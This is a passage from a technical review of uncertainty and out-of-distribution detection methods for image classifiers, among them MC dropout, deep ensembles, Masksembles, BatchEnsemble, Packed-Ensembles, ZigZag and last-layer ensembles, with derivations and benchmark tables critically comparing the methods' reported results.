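| Constant functions: $k = 1$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Straight lines through the origin: $k = x x'$ | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Smooth functions with only local correlation: $k = e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$ | 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

All three rows are exact Bayesian inference from the same observation. If the functions are constant, uncertainty is the same at every input and cannot be used to detect out-of-distribution inputs. If they are lines through the origin, uncertainty is lower at $x = 0$ than at the training input, although the model has seen no data at $x = 0$. Only the local prior matches the intuition that uncertainty should be higher away from the data. The formula for the uncertainty does not include the observed value, so no result at $x = 1$ could correct a prior that is unsuitable for detection.

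People do not usually choose a neural network's prior over functions directly. It follows from the architecture and the distribution of the weights, which they choose for other reasons, such as accuracy. A local prior, which leaves predictions free far from the training data, is also hard to use with images. A new photograph of a cat can be far, pixel by pixel, from every cat in the training set, so such a prior would make the classifier uncertain about the cat as well. To generalise, a classifier has to let its training data constrain predictions at some distance, and the same constraint can extend to out-of-distribution inputs.

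This weakens the theoretical case for MC dropout as a detector. Even if it approximated Bayesian inference perfectly, we would still need to know that the underlying model's prior leaves predictions uncertain on OOD inputs. A method with no Bayesian justification may also detect OOD inputs well if its predictions happen to differ on them.

### Averaging inside large networks

Disagreement can also disappear between the parts of a network and its output. Kirsch starts from ensembles of ensembles, in which each prediction is the average of a group of networks. For groups of equal size, the chain rule for MI gives

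$$\text{MI}_{\text{all networks}} = \text{MI}_{\text{between groups}} + \text{average MI}_{\text{within groups}}$$

In the earlier split of case B into two groups with identical averages, all 0.92 bits of MI lie within the groups. If each group instead contains two matching predictions, all 0.92 bits lie between the groups. The total disagreement is the same in both cases, but a detector that uses only the group averages cannot measure the part within the groups.

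As randomly formed groups grow, each one becomes a good sample of the distribution of networks that the training procedure could produce. The MI within a group and the MI of all the networks together then both approach the MI of that distribution, so their difference, the MI between groups, tends to 0. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse.

The AUROC in his test with 24 CIFAR-10 networks may also have declined partly because larger groups left fewer predictions to compare. (The text describes the networks as Wide-ResNet-28-1, but a caption describes them as ResNet-50.) The total stayed at 24, so the number of groups fell from 24 to 2 as their size grew from 1 to 12. Two predictions can have an MI of at most 1 bit and give a much noisier estimate than 24 do. A small regression experiment avoided this problem by always using ten groups, with 1 to 64 networks in each. The spread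 still shrank as the groups grew, and the same happened with random forests, which average many decision trees.

Kirsch then proposes that a single large network may be an implicit ensemble. A wide layer sums the contributions of many units, much as an ensemble averages many predictions. If the units act as ensemble members, two wide networks will resemble two large ensembles, and their outputs will be similar even if their individual units differ.

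To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and used images of clothing as OOD inputs. The smallest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the largest were 128 times as wide. Accuracy on the digits stayed between 98.0% and 98.7%.

| Width factor | Mean MI on digits | Mean MI on clothing | AUROC with MI | AUROC with total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
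| 1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 | 0.847 |
| 32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| 128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

MI shrank on both kinds of image, as the hypothesis predicts, but detection improved slightly. AUROC depends only on how the detector orders the inputs. MI fell to about a quarter of its original value on the digits but only to about half on the clothing, so the ratio of mean MI on clothing to mean MI on digits rose from about 6 to more than 11. A smaller spread is therefore no evidence of a worse detector, but a threshold chosen for a narrow network will not suit a wide one.

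The result may be specific to easy data. Kirsch reports that Fellaji and Pennerath, whose digit experiment he reproduced, found that OOD detection deteriorated markedly when they trained ensembles of this kind on CIFAR-10. In the digit experiment, total entropy (the overall uncertainty of the ten networks' average prediction) also beat MI (the disagreement between the networks) at every width, though never by more than 0.01.

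If a wide network contains an implicit ensemble, it should be possible to extract it. Kirsch trained ten masks on one network with a width factor of 64. Each mask kept some of the weights and switched off the rest, and training rewarded the masks for differing from one another while still classifying the training digits correctly. Measured by MI, the ten sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. But their total entropy was worse at detecting clothing than the original network's softmax entropy.

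It is also unclear whether the masks revealed existing disagreement or created it, since the training rewarded differences between them. Kirsch tried a version without mask training on large pretrained image networks. He removed the step that averages over positions in the image, so each part of the image gave its own prediction. The results were mixed and concerned the ranking of likely errors on ImageNet-style photographs, not OOD detection. He describes the experiments as consistent with implicit ensembling but not as proof of it.

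Spread can also vanish for a simpler reason, which he had raised in an informal note in March 2021. Networks that become better at recognising unfamiliar inputs should give flatter predictions on them. If every member of an ensemble does this, the predictions all look like case A, and MI falls because each network has improved.

### Infinitely wide networks

Kirsch connects the collapse to the theory of infinitely wide networks. He writes that, under suitable conditions, such networks converge to identical functions regardless of their random initialization, so they do not disagree at all. He calls the link to implicit ensembling speculative, but his claim that the networks converge to identical functions is too strong.

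Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) show in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that an infinitely wide network behaves during training like a linear model in its weights. When it is trained with squared loss, its test predictions are "drawn from a Gaussian process". Each random initialization gives a different draw, so networks can still disagree after training.

The linear model makes the reason clear. Let $f_0$ be the network's function before training, $X$ the training inputs and $y$ their targets. If gradient descent drives the squared loss to zero, the final prediction is

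$$f(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(y - f_0(X)\big)$$

where the kernel $K$ measures how much a training step at one input changes the prediction at another. In the infinite-width limit, $K$ is the same for every random start, but $f_0$ is not. At a training input, the correction cancels $f_0$ and leaves the target. At an input that the kernel barely connects to the training data, the correction is small and most of $f_0$ remains. The two-weight model at the start of this section works in the same way, with $w_2 x$ as the part of $f_0$ that training never touches.

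Infinitely wide networks become identical if $f_0$ is zero everywhere, for instance because someone subtracts the initial function from the output, but width alone does not make them identical. The prior is a problem here too, because where the networks disagree depends on the distribution of $f_0$ and the kernel, and both depend on the architecture. An unusual photograph can still get the same prediction from every network if the kernel connects it strongly to the training images.

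These results are exact only for infinitely wide networks. Lee and colleagues report excellent agreement between networks of practical size and their linear versions, including with loss functions other than squared loss. However, the Gaussian process result is for squared loss, and most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy.

### Fisher information and training randomness

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, ask what the disagreement in a deep ensemble measures. They first derive an approximation to Bayesian MI for a model trained on $n$ examples:

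$$\text{MI}(x) \approx \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sigma_k^2(x)}{p_k(x)}, \qquad \sigma_k^2(x) = \nabla p_k(x)^{\top}\,\mathcal{I}^{-1}\,\nabla p_k(x)$$

Here $p_k(x)$ is the true probability of class $k$, the gradient $\nabla p_k(x)$ describes how the prediction changes with each parameter, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely an average training example determines the parameters. The inverse $\mathcal{I}^{-1}$ is large for combinations of parameters that the data determine only loosely, so $\sigma_k^2$ is large when the prediction for $x$ depends on one of these combinations.

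The formula also includes an effect that works against detection. With two classes, let $v$ be the variance that remains in the difference between the two logits. A small change in this difference changes the probability $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so the variance of the probability is about $p^2(1-p)^2 v$. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$\text{MI}(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,v$$

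in natural-logarithm units. Far from the data, $v$ may grow, but $p(1-p)$ shrinks as the prediction becomes confident. Suppose the difference between the logits is $\theta x$, where $\theta$ has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. At $x = 1$ the MI is about 0.012 bits. At $x = 5$ the variance of the logit difference is 25 times as large, but the MI is only about 0.001 bits. Nearly all plausible values of $\theta$ are positive, so all the plausible models are confident in the same class. Exact Bayesian inference can therefore run into the same problem as the ReLU networks of Hein and colleagues.

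Jain and Bates next compared two sources of disagreement. They made several versions of the dataset by giving the training examples random weights, then trained networks on each version from several random seeds, which set the networks' starting weights and the order of the examples. The chain rule that Kirsch used splits the MI of all the networks into two parts. The part between dataset versions measures sensitivity to the data, and the part within each version measures the randomness of training.

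Jain and Bates ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, 900 images of skin lesions and a set of news articles. The data part averaged 0.21 times the training part for CIFAR-10, 0.42 for the news articles, 0.50 for ImageNet and 0.55 for the skin lesions. Training randomness therefore made up roughly 65% to 83% of the two parts combined. An ordinary deep ensemble, which varies only the seed, closely matched the training part, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. They conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture most of a sound estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

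The exact shares depend partly on how the variation is grouped. Some variation arises only from a particular combination of seed and dataset. Grouping by dataset counts it as training randomness, while grouping by seed would count it as sensitivity to the data. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for only 15 epochs and reached an average accuracy of 83%, so longer training might change the balance. All the measurements come from ordinary test examples, and the proportions could differ on OOD inputs.

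The gap between the theorem and the experiments is more serious. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities and that the data eventually single out one set of parameters. Jain and Bates acknowledge that these assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. If they held, training on a large dataset should give almost the same result from every seed, so training randomness should contribute almost nothing to the spread. In the experiments, it contributed the largest part. The theorem therefore supports MI for models unlike these networks. The experiments show that an ensemble without reweighted data reproduces most of the spread, but they do not establish that variation between seeds measures missing knowledge.

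This is a problem for methods that use a single network, because that network was trained from only one random start and with one ordering of the data. Jain and Bates used a network trained on handwritten digits to estimate how its predictions would change if the training examples were weighted differently. The MI of 100 such estimated predictions correlated with the MI from MC dropout but was about a tenth as large. They suggest that the estimate was too low because it used a single trained network and so missed the randomness of training, but MC dropout also uses a single trained network. The spread from one network thus depends heavily on how the method varies the network, and a larger spread isn't necessarily more accurate.

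## Sampling, masking or re-running one network

A trained network normally gives the same output every time for the same input, so getting several predictions from it requires changing something between runs. MC dropout changes which units are active. Other methods add noise to the weights, give each prediction its own fixed part of the network, or run the network again with its first answer as an extra input. Some of these methods start from a trained classifier. Others train several predictors at once inside one network, which takes less computation than training them separately but is still a form of ensemble training.

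### Noise fitted to each weight

The method of probabilistic trust intervals adds a width $\sigma_i$ to each weight $w_i$ of a trained classifier, without changing the trained weights. At test time, it draws new weights from Gaussian distributions with means $w_i$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$, so the widths control how much the weights vary but don't set hard limits. It runs the input through the network once per draw and computes a score from how well the outputs agree.

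Only ID data go into fitting the widths. The cost function includes $-\log\sigma_i$, which falls as the interval widens. The classification loss on ID data and the fluctuation of the outputs on those data pull the other way. Fitting stops when the classification loss starts to rise or the fluctuation stops shrinking. A simplified version with one weight shows the effect. If noise of width $\sigma$ raises the cost on ID data by $h\sigma^2$, the total to minimise is

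$$h\sigma^2 - \lambda\log\sigma$$

where $\lambda$ is the importance of the logarithmic term. The minimum is at $\sigma = \sqrt{\lambda/2h}$, so a weight with an $h$ 100 times smaller gets an interval 10 times as wide.

For small widths, the noise gives a logit $f(x)$ a variance of about

$$\sum_i \sigma_i^2\left(\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2$$

The spread is therefore large when a prediction depends on weights that have little effect on predictions for ID data. An idealized example is the model $f(x) = w_1 + w_2x$, trained only at $x=0$. Changing $w_2$ does not affect the prediction there, so the interval for $w_2$ can be wide while the interval for $w_1$ stays narrow. If the width is 0.1 for $w_1$ and 1 for $w_2$, the standard deviation of the prediction is 0.1 at $x=0$ and 3.0 at $x=3$. One trained copy now produces the disagreement that earlier required two copies with different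 starting weights.

However, the training data often constrain combinations of weights, and a separate interval for each weight cannot represent such a constraint. Suppose $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and $x_1 = x_2$ in every training example. The data then determine $w_1 + w_2$ but not $w_1 - w_2$. Two networks trained from different random starts would make the same prediction for the familiar input (1, 1) but different predictions for the unfamiliar input (1, −1). Independent noise on the weights gives both predictions the same variance, $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2$, so the score cannot distinguish the two inputs.

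The method's developers tested it on five networks: small convolutional networks for handwritten digits and house numbers, and three larger ones (VGG-16, ResNet-20 and DenseNet-100) for CIFAR-10. Fitting the widths took from 0.15 to about seven passes through the training data. Classification accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points in four networks and fell from 95.9% to 94.4% in the house-number network. Storing a width for every weight doubles the number of parameters.

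The table gives false positive rates, in per cent, at the 95% setting. The deep ensemble had two members to match the two weight samples of the trust-interval method.

| Trained on | OOD inputs | MSP | Deep ensemble | Trust intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 27.5 | 36.9 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (VGG-16) | CIFAR-100 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 67.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-20) | CIFAR-100 | 70.7 | 83.0 | 64.4 |
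| CIFAR-10 (DenseNet-100) | CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 69.7 | 68.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (VGG-16) | Handwritten numerals | 61.5 | 88.3 | 54.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-20) | Handwritten numerals | 58.9 | 44.1 | 48.2 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 43.8 | 66.1 | 37.0 |
| House numbers | Handwritten numerals | 49.0 | 45.5 | 51.0 |
| House numbers | Gaussian noise | 20.0 | 60.7 | 1.6 |

Trust intervals beat MSP in eight of the nine tests, with a median improvement of about 7 points. The gains were largest for clothing and pure noise, which look nothing like the training images. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set, the gain was between 1.5 and 6.4 points and the error rate stayed above 64%.

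The fitting matters as well as the noise. When the developers added standard Gaussian noise to every weight of the digit network, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 10%. With much weaker noise, the false positive rate against clothing images was about 55%, twice that of plain MSP.

The ensemble column is less convincing, because the deep ensemble did worse than MSP in six of the nine tests, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. Using two predictions for each method equalises the number of forward passes, but it also favours trust intervals. Two separately trained networks can easily pick the same wrong class by chance, whereas small random changes to the weights nearly always move the output a little. In the digit test, scores from two, five and ten weight samples had almost the same distribution, so trust intervals lose little by using only two,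 but a deep ensemble normally has about five members. The comparison also left out MC dropout, the closest existing method.

In a further test on CIFAR-10 photographs, agreement between the outputs clearly separated images with added noise from clean ones. The developers count this as a success, but noise is only a covariate shift, so for many uses flagging the noisy images would be a false alarm.

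### Several predictors in one network

Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2020), in *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, suggest that MC dropout gives similar predictions from different masks because it draws new masks at every training step, so each unit has to work with any other unit and the sub-networks are pushed towards the same answer. Masksembles instead fixes a small number of masks before training. Each training example passes through one mask chosen at random, and each test input passes through all of them.

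The overlap between masks is adjustable. To build masks that each keep $c$ units, the method starts with $cS$ positions, where $S$ is at least 1, and lets each mask pick $c$ of them at random. It then deletes any position that no mask has picked. Two masks share about $c/S$ positions and together cover about $2c - c/S$, so the shared fraction is

$$\frac{c/S}{2c - c/S} = \frac{1}{2S-1}$$

With $S=1$ the masks are identical, with $S=2$ they share a third of their units, and with $S=5$ they share a ninth. As $S$ grows, the sub-networks approach separate networks. If $S$ stays fixed and the number of masks grows, training rarely uses the same mask twice and the method becomes MC dropout.

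In a layer of fixed width, less overlap between masks leaves each predictor with fewer units. On ImageNet, reducing the shared fraction from 0.7 to 0.2 at constant network size lowered accuracy from 72% to 70%, while four full networks reached 74%. Enlarging the network avoids this problem. A Masksembles network 2.3 times the size of a single CIFAR-10 network reached an AUROC of 0.94 at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, the same as four separate networks. MC dropout reached 0.92 and the single network 0.91. Masksembles trained in 16 minutes, compared with 40 for the ensemble.

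Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, share far more between predictors. In each layer all the members use one weight matrix $W$, and member $i$ has only two vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$. Its weights are

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^\top)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The matrix $r_i s_i^\top$ has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one another. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and each member adds only 1,024 numbers. Wen and colleagues put the memory cost of four members at 10% extra parameters for a ResNet-32, whereas three additional networks would add 300%.

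Multiplying the layer's inputs by $r_i$, applying $W$ and multiplying the outputs by $s_i$ gives the same result as applying $W_i$, so the hardware can process all members in one batch without building any $W_i$. With four members, Wen and colleagues report a threefold speed-up over an ordinary ensemble at test time. This comes from running the members in parallel, because each input still passes through the network four times. If the batch size is unchanged, each member trains on only a quarter of the examples in each step, so Wen and colleagues recommend larger batches.

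*Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (2020) describes BatchEnsemble as an ensemble over a low-rank subspace. In practice, a member can scale all the connections of a unit together but cannot adjust them one by one. For inputs $a$ and $b$ and outputs $c$ and $d$, the ratio

$$\frac{W_{ac}\,W_{bd}}{W_{ad}\,W_{bc}}$$

is the same in every member, because the scaling factors cancel. Separate networks have no such restriction, so BatchEnsemble rules out many of the ways in which their predictions could come to differ.

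*Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (Laurent, Lafage and colleagues, 2022) instead uses grouped convolutions to build predictors that share no weights. An ordinary convolutional layer computes each output channel from all the input channels, whereas a grouped convolution divides the channels into groups and makes connections only within each group. If the groups stay separate from the first layer to the last, the network consists of $M$ small networks side by side. One forward pass gives $M$ predictions, and a training error in one small network never affects the weights of another.

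Small networks tend to be less accurate, so the method widens the whole network by a factor $\alpha$. It can also split each small network into $\gamma$ further groups to save parameters. A convolutional layer then has $\alpha^2/(M\gamma)$ times as many weights as in the original network, where $M$ is the number of predictors. With $M = 4$ and $\alpha = \gamma = 2$, the layer has half as many weights. With $\alpha = M$ and $\gamma = 1$, it has $M$ times as many, the same as a full deep ensemble.

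MIMO (multi-input multi-output), by Havasi and colleagues, separates its predictors through training. The network takes $M$ images at once and has $M$ output layers. During training the images differ and each output classifies its own image, so the network learns to process them along largely separate paths. At test time the same image fills all $M$ input slots, and one forward pass gives $M$ predictions. Only the first and last layers need to grow, but the paths must share the limited capacity of the layers in between.

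Masksembles, BatchEnsemble, Packed-Ensembles and MIMO only partly meet the condition of "no separately trained ensemble", because each trains several predictors jointly in one run. Packed-Ensembles meets it least, because its predictors share no weights and could have been trained on different machines. Its success would show that small networks make a good ensemble, but not that one network contains useful disagreement. These methods also cannot simply be added to a finished classifier. Wen and colleagues freeze $W$ and train only new vectors in one application, but those vectors serve a series of different tasks instead of giving several predictions for the same one.

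### A comparison on house numbers

Laurent and colleagues ran all four designs on the same data. They trained three standard networks on CIFAR-10, used images of house numbers as OOD inputs, took four predictions per input and averaged the results over five runs. Each cell gives AUROC, followed by the false positive rate at the 95% setting.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
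| Single network | 0.897 / 33.8% | 0.919 / 23.6% | 0.932 / 20.4% |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.878 / 32.1% | 0.913 / 20.1% | 0.925 / 22.1% |
| MIMO | 0.902 / 28.6% | 0.908 / 26.0% | 0.906 / 30.9% |
| Masksembles | 0.895 / 27.8% | 0.922 / 22.1% | 0.950 / 14.5% |
| Packed-Ensembles | 0.913 / 23.2% | 0.952 / 14.4% | 0.965 / 11.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.913 / 18.0% | 0.947 / 15.5% | 0.960 / 12.5% |

Packed-Ensembles performed about as well as the deep ensemble, apart from a higher false positive rate on the smallest network. BatchEnsemble had a lower AUROC than the single network in all three columns, and MIMO beat the single network only on ResNet-18. The methods that share most of their weights did worst, which fits the idea that predictors need independence to be useful. However, the designs also differ in width and in how they train, so these results don't isolate the effect of independence.

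Durasov and colleagues tested Masksembles by keeping the number of units per predictor constant and gradually reducing the overlap between masks. Accuracy, calibration (how well the stated probabilities match the actual error rate) and OOD detection all moved from the level of a single network towards that of an ensemble. But the total number of weights also rose, so some of the improvement may have come from the network's larger size.

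The scores in the table also don't measure disagreement. Laurent and colleagues used the MSP of the average of the four predictions, and switched to mutual information (MI) only for their ImageNet tests. The uncertainty measures named for classification in the Masksembles experiments are also entropy and the top probability. These results therefore show that joint training can replace separate training, at least in Packed-Ensembles, but they don't show whether the spread contributed anything, because the gains may come from averaging alone.

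### Feeding a network its own answer

ZigZag scores a difference between outputs directly, and needs only two. Durasov, Dorndorf and colleagues (2022), in *ZigZag*, extend the first layer of a network so that it accepts a label as well as an image. During training, the network sees each image $x$ once with a blank label and once with the correct label $y$, and has to output $y$ both times. If $g$ is the network and $\mathcal{L}$ the ordinary classification loss, the total loss is

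$$\mathcal{L}\big(g(x,0),\,y\big) + \mathcal{L}\big(g(x,y),\,y\big)$$

No correct label is available at test time, so the first pass computes $y_0 = g(x,0)$. The second computes $y_1 = g(x,y_0)$, and the score is the distance $\lVert y_0 - y_1\rVert$. If $y_0$ is right, the second pass resembles a training example and should return the same answer. A wrong $y_0$ gives the network a combination of image and label that was absent from training, so its output should be unpredictable.

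The weak point in this argument is that the network can do well on the second part of the loss by copying the label it receives. Suppose it learns to copy the label and round it to the nearest certain answer. A first prediction of (0.6, 0.4) becomes (1, 0), a distance of 0.57, while (0.99, 0.01) also becomes (1, 0), a distance of 0.014. With two classes, the score would then rank inputs exactly as MSP does and miss a confident error on an OOD image. Comparing the score with the entropy of the network's own first prediction would help show whether trained ZigZag networks behave this way, but the experiments compare ZigZag only with the entropy of a separate, ordinarily trained network.

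The gains over that network were large. The methods that sample repeatedly used five predictions each, and the AUROC values in the table are averages over three random seeds.

| Method | Digits against clothing | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | ImageNet against ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.773 | 0.825 | 0.51 |
| MC dropout | 0.953 | 0.854 | 0.52 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.965 | 0.877 | 0.53 |
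| Masksembles | 0.963 | 0.900 | 0.52 |
| ZigZag | 0.982 | 0.901 | 0.54 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.984 | 0.915 | 0.56 |

ZigZag came close to the deep ensemble with two passes through one network. It beat the ensemble when the training classes were the digits 0 to 4 and the OOD inputs were the digits 5 to 9, with an AUROC of 0.994 against 0.979. These good results come from small images with few classes. On ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to be difficult for ImageNet classifiers, every method was close to chance.

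Durasov and colleagues write that ZigZag and deep ensembles significantly exceed the other baselines. Their CIFAR-10 results do not support this, because ZigZag led Masksembles by 0.001 and each result had a standard deviation of 0.002. They also limited MC dropout, BatchEnsemble and Masksembles to the last two layers of the digit network, the last three of the CIFAR-10 network and the last five of the ImageNet network. If the earlier layers process an unfamiliar image as if it were a familiar one, varying only the final layers may not make the predictions disagree.

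### Costs

The following table lists parameters and forward passes relative to a single ordinary network. The values for the jointly trained ensembles are based on four predictions, and those for trust intervals are based on two.

| Method | Training needed | Parameters | Forward passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust intervals | Fitting widths for a finished network | 2× | 2 |
| Masksembles | Full training with masks | 1× to 2.3× | 4 |
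| BatchEnsemble | Full joint training | Up to 1.1× | 4, in one batch |
| MIMO | Full training on several images at once | About 1× | 1 |
| Packed-Ensembles | Full training of a regrouped network | 0.5× to 0.7× | 1 |
| ZigZag | Full training with a changed first layer | About 1× | 2 |
| Deep ensemble of four | Four full trainings | 4× | 4 |

The number of forward passes is only a rough guide to computation. Laurent and colleagues counted 2.22 billion multiply-add operations per image for BatchEnsemble on ResNet-18, the same as for the deep ensemble and four times as many as for the single network. Packed-Ensembles needed 0.48 billion, fewer than the single network's 0.56 billion.

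The only methods in the table that work on an existing classifier without retraining it are trust intervals and, if the classifier was trained with dropout, MC dropout.

### How much the developers' own tests can show

Masksembles, BatchEnsemble, Packed-Ensembles and ZigZag date from 2020 to 2022, and the papers that introduced them compare them with the baselines of that time. The results show what each method could do under favourable conditions, but they do not give a reliable ranking.

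Three of the papers test Masksembles on the same pair of datasets, CIFAR-10 and house numbers, which gives an idea of how uncertain its benefit is. Masksembles improved AUROC over a single network by 0.03 in the paper that introduced it, and by 0.075 in the ZigZag experiments, although there it affected only the last three layers. In the experiments of Laurent and colleagues, the change ranged from −0.002 to 0.018, depending on the network. BatchEnsemble improved AUROC by 0.052 in the ZigZag experiments but reduced it by 0.006 to 0.019 in those of Laurent and colleagues.

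Much of this variation comes from the baseline. The single network had an AUROC of 0.825 in the ZigZag experiments and between 0.897 and 0.932 in the other two papers, and a weak baseline is easier to improve. *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski) found that detection measures were unstable even between variants of the same ResNet architecture. Repeating a run with different random seeds does not reveal this instability, because the architecture and training recipe stay fixed.

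Results for two-member deep ensembles vary even more. In the trust-interval experiments, the ensemble trained on digits and tested on clothing had an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) of 0.56. AUPR is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing when the two kinds of input are equally common, as they are in the standard test sets. In the ZigZag experiments, an ensemble of the same size reached 0.95 on the same data. The networks and probably the scores differed, but the gap is so wide that outperforming the ensemble in the trust-interval experiments is weak evidence that trust intervals would outperform a well-built one. Their improvement over MSP is more convincing, because the MSP baseline in those experiments already had an AUPR of 0.97 and trust intervals reached 0.99.

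## Several heads and training for disagreement

Most of an image classifier's computation turns the image into a list of numbers called features. The output layer, or head, then turns the features into class probabilities with little further computation. A last-layer ensemble puts several heads on one shared network, so it makes several predictions per image but runs the shared layers only once. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (Anumasa, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses networks with about 12.5 million parameters in the shared part and about 0.1 million in each head, so five heads add only 4% more parameters.

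The heads receive only the shared features $\varphi(x)$, so they can detect only inputs whose features are unusual. Training the heads cannot remove this limit.

### Why heads become alike

When the shared network is frozen and each head is a single linear layer, training a head with cross-entropy is a convex problem. Different random starts can't lead to separate local minima, so heads that receive the same features and labels all move towards the same solution.

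With squared loss we can follow this step by step. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the weights of two heads for one class, and let $\Sigma$ be the average of $\varphi(x)\varphi(x)^\top$ over the training data. The labels affect both heads equally and cancel out of the difference, so after $t$ gradient steps of size $\eta$ we have

$$\delta_t = (I - \eta\Sigma)^t\,\delta_0$$

After $t$ steps, the difference is multiplied by $(1-\eta s)^t$ along a direction in which the features have a mean square of $s$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and 1,000 steps, the difference practically vanishes along a direction with $s = 1$ but keeps 90% of its size along one with $s = 0.001$.

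The remaining disagreement between the heads therefore lies in directions that the training features rarely take. This is roughly where disagreement is useful for detection, but it is only left over from the random starting weights, and longer training gradually removes it.

Gillis and Spadon (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, offer a different explanation, that the heads converge because they share every gradient through the network below them. This cannot explain most of their results, because they usually freeze the shared network before training the heads, so no gradient reaches it. Sharing gradients may still make the heads converge more. When they trained two-layer heads together with the shared network on handwritten digits, the variance between the heads' predictions was about a fifth of its value with a frozen network.

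In two networks trained on five CIFAR-10 classes, the weights of 32 ordinary heads had a mean absolute cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means parallel.

### Different weights and different outputs

To discourage similar weights, Gillis and Spadon add the mean squared cosine between the heads' weight vectors to the loss. This lowers the mean absolute cosine from 0.96 to about 0.02 or 0.03 but changes detection much less. Using mutual information (MI), AUROC on the five held-out CIFAR-10 classes rose from 0.646 to 0.656 on the weaker network and from 0.746 to 0.771 on the stronger one. On house numbers, it fell slightly on the weaker network.

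Heads with orthogonal weights can still give the same predictions. Suppose there are two features and the second is always 0 in the training data. Heads with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but both output $a$ for the features $(a, 0)$. Their predictions differ only when the second feature is nonzero, which is ideal for a detector. But the penalty does not ensure this, because it does not depend on which directions the data occupy.

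Gillis and Spadon's own method penalises similar activations instead. Each of the $M$ heads first computes a short embedding of $D$ numbers and then its logits. Let $Z$ contain the embeddings of all heads, centred, with one row for each of $N$ training examples. The added penalty is

$$\frac{1}{MD}\left\lVert \frac{1}{N}Z^\top Z - I\right\rVert_F^2$$

The penalty is zero when every number in the embeddings has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with all the others. In the digit experiment, 32 heads each produce 32 numbers, for a total of 1,024, computed from 128 shared features. If the embeddings are linear in the features, at most 128 of the numbers can be mutually uncorrelated, so the penalty can reduce but not eliminate the overlap between heads.

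In the two-feature example, this penalty would treat the ideal pair of heads as collapsed because their outputs are perfectly correlated on the training data. The penalty makes heads differ on familiar inputs because this is expected to make them differ more on unfamiliar ones.

Their main test used a ResNet-18 with 32 heads, trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and scored each image by MI. The near OOD sets were CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far sets were handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. The table also includes a nearest-neighbour score, the distance from an image's features to those of its 50th closest training image.

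| Detector on the same network | AUROC near / far | FPR@95 near / far |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, one head | 0.859 / 0.909 | 53% / 28% |
| Energy, one head | 0.853 / 0.915 | 68% / 36% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.887 / 0.934 | 43% / 22% |
| Ordinary heads | 0.812 / 0.858 | 90% / 90% |
| Heads with orthogonal weights | 0.843 / 0.892 | 77% / 34% |
| Heads with the covariance penalty | 0.858 / 0.912 | 66% / 29% |

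The covariance penalty gives the best of the three last-layer ensembles, but its MI score only matches MSP, which needs just one ordinary head. At the 95% setting, it accepts more of the near-OOD images than MSP does. Gillis and Spadon present the method as a way to recover diversity with little extra computation, and do not claim the best detection. They note that the nearest-neighbour score has to store the features of the whole training set.

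They also compare the penalised heads with two-layer heads trained without the penalty, which reached 0.725 on near OOD images and 0.758 on far ones, so the extra layer alone does not produce the gain. But the unpenalised two-layer heads did much worse than ordinary one-layer heads, so about two thirds of the penalty's improvement on near OOD images only makes up for what the extra layer lost.

On a small network trained on five CIFAR-10 classes, greater diversity made detection worse. The comparison scored multi-prediction methods, each with ten predictions, by mutual information (MI) and the single network by maximum softmax probability (MSP). Results were averaged over ten seeds.

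| Method | Prediction variance (thousandths) | AUROC, held-out classes | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | none | 0.623 | 0.723 |
| Heads with orthogonal weights | 0.05 | 0.644 | 0.679 |
| Heads with the covariance penalty | 9.3 | 0.591 | 0.605 |
| Deep ensemble | 22.1 | 0.666 | 0.672 |

The penalty raised the variance on ID images about 170-fold, and AUROC fell on both tests. The deep ensemble had even more variance but performed better than the penalised heads, so the amount of spread cannot explain their poor detection. The ensemble's disagreement was still less effective than a single network's MSP at detecting house numbers, which suggests that MI was a poor score on this pair of datasets even with separately trained networks.

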